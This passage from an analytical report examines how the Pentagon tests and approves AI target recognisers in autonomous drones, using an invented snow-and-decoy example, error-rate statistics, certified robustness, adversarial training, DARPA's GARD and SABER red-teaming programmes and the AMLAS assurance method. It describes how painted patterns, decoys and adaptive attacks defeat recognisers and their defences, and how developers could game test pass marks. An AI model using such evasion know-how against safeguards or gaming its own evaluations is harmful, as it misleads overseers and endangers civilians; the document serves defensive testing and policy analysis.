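An invented example shows what could go unnoticed without this evidence. A group of drones searches an area containing 1,000 objects. Twenty are enemy troop carriers, and the rest are non-targets such as buses, tractors and wrecks. The recogniser accepts 95 per cent of the targets and 0.5 per cent of the non-targets, and the drones attack every object it accepts. On average, they attack 19 troop carriers and 4.9 other objects, so about 79 per cent of attacks are on targets.

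Suppose snow falls and the recogniser starts to accept 3 per cent of non-targets. This is distribution shift, and no enemy is involved. Or suppose the weather stays fine but the enemy adds 40 decoys, and the recogniser accepts 70 per cent of them.

| | Ordinary conditions | Snow | 40 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on troop carriers | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Attacks on decoys | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Attacks on other non-targets | 4.9 | 29.4 | 4.9 |
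| Share of attacks that hit a target | 79% | 39% | 37% |
| Share of targets attacked (recall) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of objects classified correctly (accuracy) | 99.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

Precision, the share of attacks that hit a target, falls by half. Two of the most common test scores barely reflect this damage. Recall does not change, and accuracy stays close to 97 per cent.

The AI manual requires programs to measure precision, but the figure depends on the mix of objects in the test. If testers used 500 targets and 500 non-targets, a balance unlikely on any battlefield, precision would be 99.5 per cent in ordinary conditions and 96.9 per cent in snow. A program could accurately report both figures and still field drones that aim three in five of their attacks at non-targets when it snows.

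### How the snow could escape both regimes

If a tenth of the test images show snow and the testers report a single average, the reported false-acceptance rate is 0.75 per cent. A planner using that figure would expect about 72 per cent of attacks to hit a target, but in snow 39 per cent would.

The snow leads to six times as many attacks on non-targets. Some of the non-targets are buses with people inside, so fatal mishaps become more likely. Yet the risk level in the hazard log might not rise. If the recogniser accepts one bus in 200 as a target, the probability is "occasional" on the example scale in MIL-STD-882E, and a possible death at that probability is already a High risk, which is the top level. The risk is still High when the recogniser accepts 3 per cent of buses.

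This could also affect whether anyone has to approve the weapon again, but only once somebody discovers the problem. One paragraph of the standard requires a new acceptance decision if the risk of a known hazard proves "higher or lower than previously recognized". The next refers to a hazard with "a higher risk level than previously assessed". A program office that relied on the second wording could argue that nothing had changed.

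Autonomy review could overlook snow in a different way. Senior officials must verify that tests assessed the drones under realistic conditions, and a summer trial on a military range might well satisfy them. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment, but winter would hardly count as one if the original approval covered "all weather". The officials may never have seen a separate score for performance in snow.

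### How the decoys could escape

The decoys cause 28 additional attacks, but if they stand in empty fields, those attacks kill nobody by accident. The number of attacks on buses and tractors does not change. Analysts therefore have no clear reason to record a higher risk in the hazard analysis. Only the snow clearly raises the risk of a mishap, although snow and decoys produce nearly the same share of wasted attacks.

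The contrast is sharper when drones are limited. When 24 drones, just enough for ordinary conditions, meet objects in random order, the decoys cut the expected number of troop carriers hit from 19 to about nine. They also cut the expected attacks on other non-targets from about five to about two, because the decoys absorb drones that would otherwise have struck something else. A safety team that counted only wrongful attacks on real vehicles would record an improvement, even though about half the troop carriers that would otherwise have been hit survived.

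The directive covers this failure in principle, but the result depends on which decoys the testers use. If they try an old type that the recogniser accepts only 10 per cent of the time, they would predict that 68 per cent of attacks will hit a target even with 40 decoys present. If the enemy uses a newer type, the actual share could fall to 37 per cent. The testers would have met the evasion requirement and the senior officials would have seen a test with decoys, but neither group would know about the weakness. A separate rate for each decoy type would at least show the officials which types nobody had tried.

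### The case for leaving the rules general

There are good reasons not to write all ten items into a directive. A printed pattern is a sensible test for a camera but useless for radar. General wording covers both sensors, as well as tricks its drafters did not foresee. For example, the directive's wording covers Russia's striped trucks, which appeared more than three years later.

Fixed measures can also be the wrong ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends revising metrics as testing proceeds, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. In the invented example, a rule requiring 95 per cent recall would have passed the recogniser in all three situations.

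The directive also delegates much of the detail. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, the director of operational test and evaluation oversees operational test standards, and the chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI. A 24-page policy document can reasonably leave error rates to specialists, but the AI manual, which the testing office wrote partly under the directive's authority, passes many of the same choices down to individual programs. A program may therefore choose the decoys for testing its own weapon, with fewer outside experts left to object.

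Secrecy is a more serious objection to the table, because classified annexes may contain detailed threat models, error rates and red-team reports. The table shows what the public rules require, and some programs surely do more. But the need to keep results secret doesn't justify leaving out the requirement to obtain them. The survivability manual, for example, publicly requires cyber testers to report how long each attack took, without revealing how any weapon performed. An annex for one drone also doesn't oblige the next program to write one.

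Developers can game a pass mark. If a recogniser had to reject 90 per cent of decoys, they could train it on the decoys they expected in the test, or raise the score threshold until it rejected nearly all the decoys along with half the real targets. Keeping some decoys secret from them would help prevent the first, and reporting missed targets alongside false engagements would expose the second. But this objection applies mainly to one item out of ten. A duty to measure and report worst-case error gives developers no number to aim for, though they could still game it by hiring a weak red team unless the report also recorded the team's effort.

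Objections about cost and delay are harder to dismiss. Soldiers may die if a cheap drone arrives six months late, and some of these items would be excessive for a weapon that an operator guides until the last few seconds. A sensible rule would require less evidence where a mistake could do less harm. If the department added only one item, the most useful would be a worst-case error under a stated threat model, provided that testers can produce a credible one, because an approving official can't infer it from ordinary test reports, which do offer some information about the other items.

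### What other reviewers found

The most substantial outside study is the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which took more than a year and concentrated on the Air Force. According to Federal News Network, it found that the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as it tests other weapons. The Air Force's test ranges and procedures are designed to test physical weapons. The study also stressed that other federal agencies have similar difficulties.

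The study's account of testing leaves a gap similar to the one in the table. Testers can check an AI system against threats that red teams have found. For broader protection, the study relies on cyber defences, which would not stop a pattern that an enemy developed on a substitute model.

The National Academies suggest making a model fail on purpose, through a simulated backdoor attack, to test whether a separate monitor detects the failure. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later. Such a test would supply evidence that both regimes lack. The same approach could measure how often a drone detects that its recogniser has become unreliable in snow.

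However, the study's remedies largely concern money, people and organisation, and it does not attribute the problem to the wording of MIL-STD-882E or the directive. The official news release, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), lists governance, workforce, research, digital infrastructure and testing among the areas that need immediate and sustained investment, along with "tailored standards and practices". The study is therefore good evidence that the Air Force could not test AI thoroughly in 2023, but weaker evidence that stricter clauses would have fixed the problem. It also predates the AI manual, whose rules on independent data and evasion address part of the study's criticism.

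An earlier account in Defense One (2021) suggests how new the subject was. Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, returned from a fellowship at MIT and asked which organisation she could join to help defend the service's algorithms. She learned that none existed, then proposed an AI red team whose main task would be to deal with vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's algorithms.

Another cause, according to researchers who work with the Pentagon's testing office, is that testers may have little access to a system's inner workings. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to evaluate AI when testers have "limited or no detailed understanding" of its algorithms. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many test methods from academic research are inadequate for defence programs because one organisation develops the system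 and another tests it. A researcher with the developer's model can search it directly for weaknesses, whereas a government tester may have only the finished product. The two papers are not independent, since Laura Freeman worked on both and an official who helped sponsor the first co-wrote the second. The AI manual's later rule on access to the trained model should help.

*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Department of Defense's developmental testing office, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". This is a fair reason for not prescribing one test method, but a weaker one for not requiring programs to state which attacker they assumed, because that does not depend on any test method.

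*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882, the US military's system-safety standard, does little to define specific remedies for each level of risk. The paper proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a car-safety standard. This could make hazard analysis more precise but would add little about deliberate spoofing, such as an enemy painting a bus to mislead a targeting system.

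A Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega report that the group gave each gap a priority and a broad corrective action, but their presentation does not list the gaps, so it is unclear whether any of them concerns deception. At least one probably concerns AI, because the group's specialist members include the office of the chief digital and AI officer.

Congress has also considered a remedy that would not depend on the definition of a mishap. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft proposal that would let Pentagon staff and contractors report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an event that "materially degrades performance", which could cover drones wasted on decoys even if nobody died. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness that could materially affect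 the mission, so a paint pattern that worked in a test should qualify. Such reports could lead programs to reopen their analysis and update their hazard logs. They would reveal less about attacks that nobody noticed, such as a disguise that made a drone fly past a real troop carrier.

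## Can the missing evidence be produced?

Testers could already produce much of the evidence that neither regime requires, such as separate error rates for snow and for each type of decoy. But no existing method can prove a useful upper limit on worst-case error against an enemy who can choose any paint or decoy. A red team can look for that worst case, but its result depends on how well it searches.

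### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a recogniser has the same probability *p* of making a mistake in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

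When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1 per cent. By the same rule, showing a rate below one in a million in the Patriot example would take about three million error-free trials, or 82 years at 100 flights a day. If the recogniser makes one mistake during testing, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million.

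On the example scale in MIL-STD-882E, about 3,000 flights without a failure could therefore support a "remote" rating, but flight tests alone could hardly ever support "improbable". A camera that records 30 frames a second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but these do not count as three million trials because, as with RAND's video calculation, successive frames are not independent.

The limit also applies only to the conditions that testers sampled. If 3,000 clean trials include 30 in snow, the limit for the whole set is 0.1 per cent, but for snow alone it is about 10 per cent. To get a 1 per cent limit for every combination of five kinds of weather, four viewing angles and three distances, a program would need 300 clean trials for each of 60 combinations, or 18,000 in all. That is a large number, but it is feasible if testers run many of the trials in a good simulator.

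Pooling earlier results can reduce the number of new trials needed. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) reports on Bayesian methods that combine data from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests with simulation results. For example, analysts might decide that 2,000 clean simulated trials are worth 500 real ones. Another 2,500 clean flights would then give roughly the same limit as 3,000 without pooling. That weighting is a judgement, however, and pooling does not help with snow if none of the earlier tests included any.

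Testers also need to evaluate the version of the model that will fly. Developers often shrink a model to fit a small onboard chip by storing its weights less precisely. NIST warns that this can make a model easier to fool, so good test results for the full-size version may not hold for the one on the drone.

Sampling is much weaker against an enemy who searches for failures. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 random paint designs on a bus and none fools the recogniser. By the rule of three, as many as 0.3 per cent of designs might still work. At that rate, an enemy who also tried 1,000 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, the red team would have to try about 58 times as many designs as the enemy and again find none that works.

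### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness avoids the search by using a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer for a particular image. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* put into its standard form in 2019. Software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The final answer is the label the model chooses most often.

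Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the size of the largest change that the guarantee covers:

R = (*s*/2) × (z(*pA*) − z(*pB*))

Here *s* is the strength of the noise, *pA* is a lower limit on the winning label's probability, and *pB* is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The inverse normal function, z, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If *s* is 0.5, *pA* is 0.99 and *pB* is 0.01, the two z values are about 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

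That is a very small change. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The guarantee covers turning one black pixel white, a change of size 1, but not turning two white, a change of about 1.41. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee covers a shift at each pixel of about half a per cent of the brightness range.

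If a bus roof fills 1,200 pixels and a pattern on it changes each by 0.3, the size of the change is about 10.4, nine times the limit. Stronger noise would raise the limit, but covering this pattern at the same vote shares would take noise nine times as strong. That much noise would obscure the image, and the model could no longer reach those vote shares.

The certificate is even less informative for a decoy. An inflatable tank is a new object, so there is no original image of a real tank from which to measure a small change. A good decoy might even receive a large certificate, because the model would label it "tank" in nearly every noisy copy, and the certificate would then show that the wrong answer is stable.

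Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence research agency, stress that a certificate does not show that an answer is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. They imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. With noise of 0.5, the formula would certify every image against changes of up to about 0.34, although the classifier is useless. They also warn that certificates can guide an attacker towards weak points, so developers should share them only with trusted people.

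Certificates can cover some other kinds of change. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes geometric changes, such as rotation, but says its certificates cannot capture every way of altering an image. Other researchers have built certificates for small patches. A painted bus roof is a much harder case because it can fill most of an overhead camera's view of the bus.

Smoothing is useful to government testers because it works with any classifier, even one whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the guarantee depends only on the class probability, the noise level and the size of the change. However, the guarantee covers the result of the vote, so the drone would have to run the same vote in flight.

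That takes a lot of computation. To establish a *pA* of 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence, the model must give the same label to about 690 noisy copies in a row, and certification often uses thousands. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the result in a single step. This helps with screening many images, but an estimate from another learned model is weaker evidence than the calculation it replaces.

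Smoothing can also issue a false certificate, because it relies on random samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the rate below 0.1 per cent but argues that even this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. For a target recogniser, that seems a minor problem compared with the paint and decoys that the certificate does not cover. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input, so its guarantee does not depend on chance. The method now works on models with a billion parameters, but it still covers only small changes to pixels.

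### Training against attacks

The other main defence is adversarial training. Developers generate adversarial examples during training, label them correctly, and have the model learn from them. NIST considers adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the three most resilient defences. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Smoothing also lowers accuracy, and formal verification struggles with large models and some of the mathematical operations they use.

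Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy uses patterned vehicles. Suppose one recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time on ordinary vehicles but only 20 per cent of the time on patterned ones. Another, trained on attacks, scores 88 and 60 per cent. The second is more accurate overall if more than about 15 per cent of vehicles carry a pattern. A test report should therefore give both scores, because publishing only the score on ordinary vehicles would favour the less robust model.

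A small demonstration from 2022 shows how a defence can fail on both attacked and ordinary images. In *SMU-DDI Cyber Autonomy Range*, Young, Bigham and colleagues (2022) altered images of a mobile home, a fire engine and a freight truck so that a network labelled all three as black swans. Noise-removal software restored the correct label only for the fire engine. With the software on, the network apparently also mistook the unaltered image of the freight truck for a school bus. Three images are too few to establish a failure rate, but they illustrate why testers should run ordinary images through a defence too.

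### Why defences fail against adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attacks that testers chose in advance. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, then designs an attack to get around it. The difference is large, and NIST cites one study that defeated 13 published defences and another that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Some of those defences had only blocked one way of searching for harmful patterns. Many attack programs improve a pattern step by step, using information about how each small change affects the model's output. A defence can hide that information, so the program fails and the model appears robust. The harmful patterns still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find them another way.

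Other defences learn only the patterns used to test them. A recogniser trained on 20 known patterns may reject all 20 without having learned anything that helps it reject a new one. The rule of three does not give a valid bound on the failure rate here, because the enemy will not pick a pattern at random from the same collection.

An adaptive test needs people who want the defence to fail. NIST recommends that researchers try to break their own defences, but notes that this is difficult and slow, which makes many evaluations less rigorous. A manufacturer that hopes to sell a drone has even less reason to try hard to break its own defence. It would be better to use a separate red team that knows how the defence works, has time to change its approach, and reports its failed attempts as well as its successes.

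The team should spend some of that time on simple tricks as well as computed patterns. Researchers who examined attacks on a commercial detector of fraudulent websites found that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Armies probably use simple tricks too, judging by the tyres and zebra stripes in Ukraine.

Adversarial testing is worth doing even though it cannot prove that a model is safe. NIST says it can block many kinds of attack and make attacks too difficult for some attackers. It also says organisations may need measures beyond testing. For a drone, these could include an abort command or a rule against using it near civilian traffic, which would limit the harm when the recogniser is wrong.

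### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A drone could also hold its fire when a detector flags something unlike its training data. Testers can measure how well this works for snow by showing the detector snowy and clear images and counting how often it raises an alarm in each case.

An alarm does not make the recogniser better, though. In the invented example of drones searching among 1,000 objects, snow led to about 29 attacks on non-targets and 19 on troop carriers. If a detector stopped 90 per cent of attacks in snow, regardless of the object, about three attacks on non-targets and two on troop carriers would remain. Far fewer buses would be hit, but the share of attacks that hit a real target would still be 39 per cent, and the drones would be almost useless until the weather cleared.

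Deliberate deception is harder to detect. NIST cites a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. It also cites an impossibility result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, and a good decoy creates this overlap. If an inflatable tank and a real one produce the same picture, no software can use that picture to tell them apart, however much data its developers collect.

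### Combining sensors

A second sensor can supply the missing information, since an inflatable tank may look like a real one on camera but appear too cold on a thermal sensor. The benefit depends on how the software combines the two inputs. If two separate recognisers must agree before an attack, each is a check on the other. A single network that receives both inputs may learn to rely mostly on the camera, in which case fooling the camera can be enough.

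NIST reports that training a model that combines several types of input on ordinary data alone does not seem to make it more robust, and that attacks on one type of input can succeed even when the others are intact. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several inputs at once. Adversarial training could in principle cover every combination of fooled sensors, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from three with two sensors to 63 with six.

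Measuring the joint failure rate is fairly simple for a known disguise. Testers place a heated decoy in front of the complete system and count how often both sensors accept it. If this never happens in 300 independent trials, the joint rate for that decoy is below about 1 per cent.

### What GARD and SABER have delivered

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), focused on defences. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), it produced open-source tools and new algorithms, some of them with researchers at Google. DARPA passed some of this work to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office as the programme wound down in fiscal 2024.

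Two of the tools are useful to testers. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed in which researchers can try a defence against known attacks and change the scenario to see whether it still works. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and that the programme helped develop further. With these tools, a weapons program can run a standard set of digital attacks cheaply and repeat them after each retraining. It still needs an adaptive red team, because an enemy may use an attack that is not in the set.

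A DARPA official said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", including against physical attacks. The public accounts include no results for a fielded target recogniser, so they do not show how well those defences would work in a weapon.

GARD's successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is about testing complete systems. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) had already written in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of AI models. One of those colleagues, Nathaniel Bastian, later became SABER's manager. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told potential contractors that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist".

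SABER is meant to create a red team that serves as a model for others and combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. DARPA plans two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle by degrading its perception. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team must consider effects on several sensors. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the system, to show how much inside knowledge helps.

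The programme scores the red team with a formula that includes the attacker's effort:

Effectiveness = 1 / (*wP* × P + *wT* × T + *wC* × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, while T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a standard scale. The three weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, a vehicle slows from 10 to 4 kilometres per hour, T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. P is then 0.4 and the score is 2.5. If a better attack with the same time and cost slows the vehicle to 2 kilometres per hour, the score rises to 3. This 20 per cent improvement is the programme's target for the third experiment in each exercise.

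Such a score is useful for comparing red teams, but an official approving a weapon would need the separate figures. A cheap attack that rarely works could score the same as an expensive one that nearly always works. The official would also need to know what went wrong, since a drone that fails its mission may have missed its target or attacked a bus.

No results from these exercises appear to be public, and the contracts are recent. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award in May. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a four-month planning stage before the first exercise. If work began in early 2026 and follows that plan, the drone exercise will not finish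 until late 2027 or early 2028. So far, SABER has shown how the Pentagon might measure the operational security risks of battlefield AI, which DARPA's *SABER* page still describes as "largely unknown".

### Assembling the evidence with AMLAS

An approving official could receive all these results and still not know whether they make a convincing case. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for organising them, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It takes developers through six stages, each of which produces evidence and a written argument for why that evidence supports a safety claim.

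| Stage | What the fictional drone's developers might supply |
|---|---|
| Scope | The recogniser's task, the places where the drone will operate, and the limit on attacks on buses |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets, such as a maximum error rate for buses in snow or with patterned roofs |
| Data | Images that cover those conditions, with an explanation of any gaps |
| Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training method, with early test results |
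| Verification | Independent tests on images withheld from the developers, plus red-team results |
| Deployment | Tests in the complete drone, including the second sensor and the detector for unfamiliar conditions |

Developers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. If the drone fails on striped buses during verification, the developers may need new images, a different model or a narrower claim about where the drone can operate.

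AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, so it works well with hazard analysis. The hazard log, or a method such as STPA-Sec, would supply the requirement that the drone must not attack buses, and AMLAS would connect that requirement to the recogniser's data and tests. This would fill a gap in MIL-STD-882E, whose software tasks reveal little about a trained network.

AMLAS does not specify an attacker or an acceptable error rate, so a team could complete every stage without considering enemy deception. To address deception, the team would have to write the threat model into the first two stages, perhaps as a conditional claim about an enemy who can paint a bus roof but has no copy of the targeting model. The supporting argument would have to state the assumption that the red team had searched for attacks at least as well as the enemy could. That assumption is hard to prove,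 but stating it would at least let an official challenge it.

### What is feasible

The table sorts the evidence by how practical it is to produce. The divisions are a judgement, and a better simulator or cheaper red-teaming would move some items into a more practical category.

| Evidence | Feasibility | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and record of the red team's effort | Now | Assumptions about the enemy may be wrong |
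| Error rates of about 1 per cent for each weather condition and known decoy | Now | Says little about other conditions or decoys |
| Joint failure rate of two sensors for a known disguise | Now | The enemy may find a better disguise |
| Rate at which a detector notices snow or fog | Now | Says little about deliberate deception |
| Adaptive red-teaming of the complete weapon | High cost | Can miss attacks that work |
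| Error rates near one in a million | High cost | Requires a simulator that matches reality |
| Certificates for small pixel changes | High cost on a small drone | Do not cover most paint or any decoys |
| Proven upper limit on error for any paint or decoy | Not yet | No method covers such large changes |
| Reliable detection of every deception | Not yet | Impossible from images that look identical |

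Producing the first group of evidence requires no new science. A program that already flies its drone past buses can repeat the test in snow, report that result separately, and record what its red team tried. This would add some cost and delay, but much less than a full SABER exercise.

Adaptive red-teaming is the most important of the expensive items because it is the only one in the table that measures how a complete weapon performs against a determined opponent. Kitware's share of SABER alone costs $4 million, which would be hard to justify for every cheap drone. Programs that use the same recogniser could share one red team and then test only what differs between their weapons, but they would still have to repeat some of the work after each retraining.

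Cost may also depend on regulation. NIST notes that in fields such as aviation and cryptography, engineers use formal verification mainly where regulations require it. A Pentagon requirement could similarly create a market for better tests of target recognisers, but it would not make it possible to prove that no paint or decoy can fool them.
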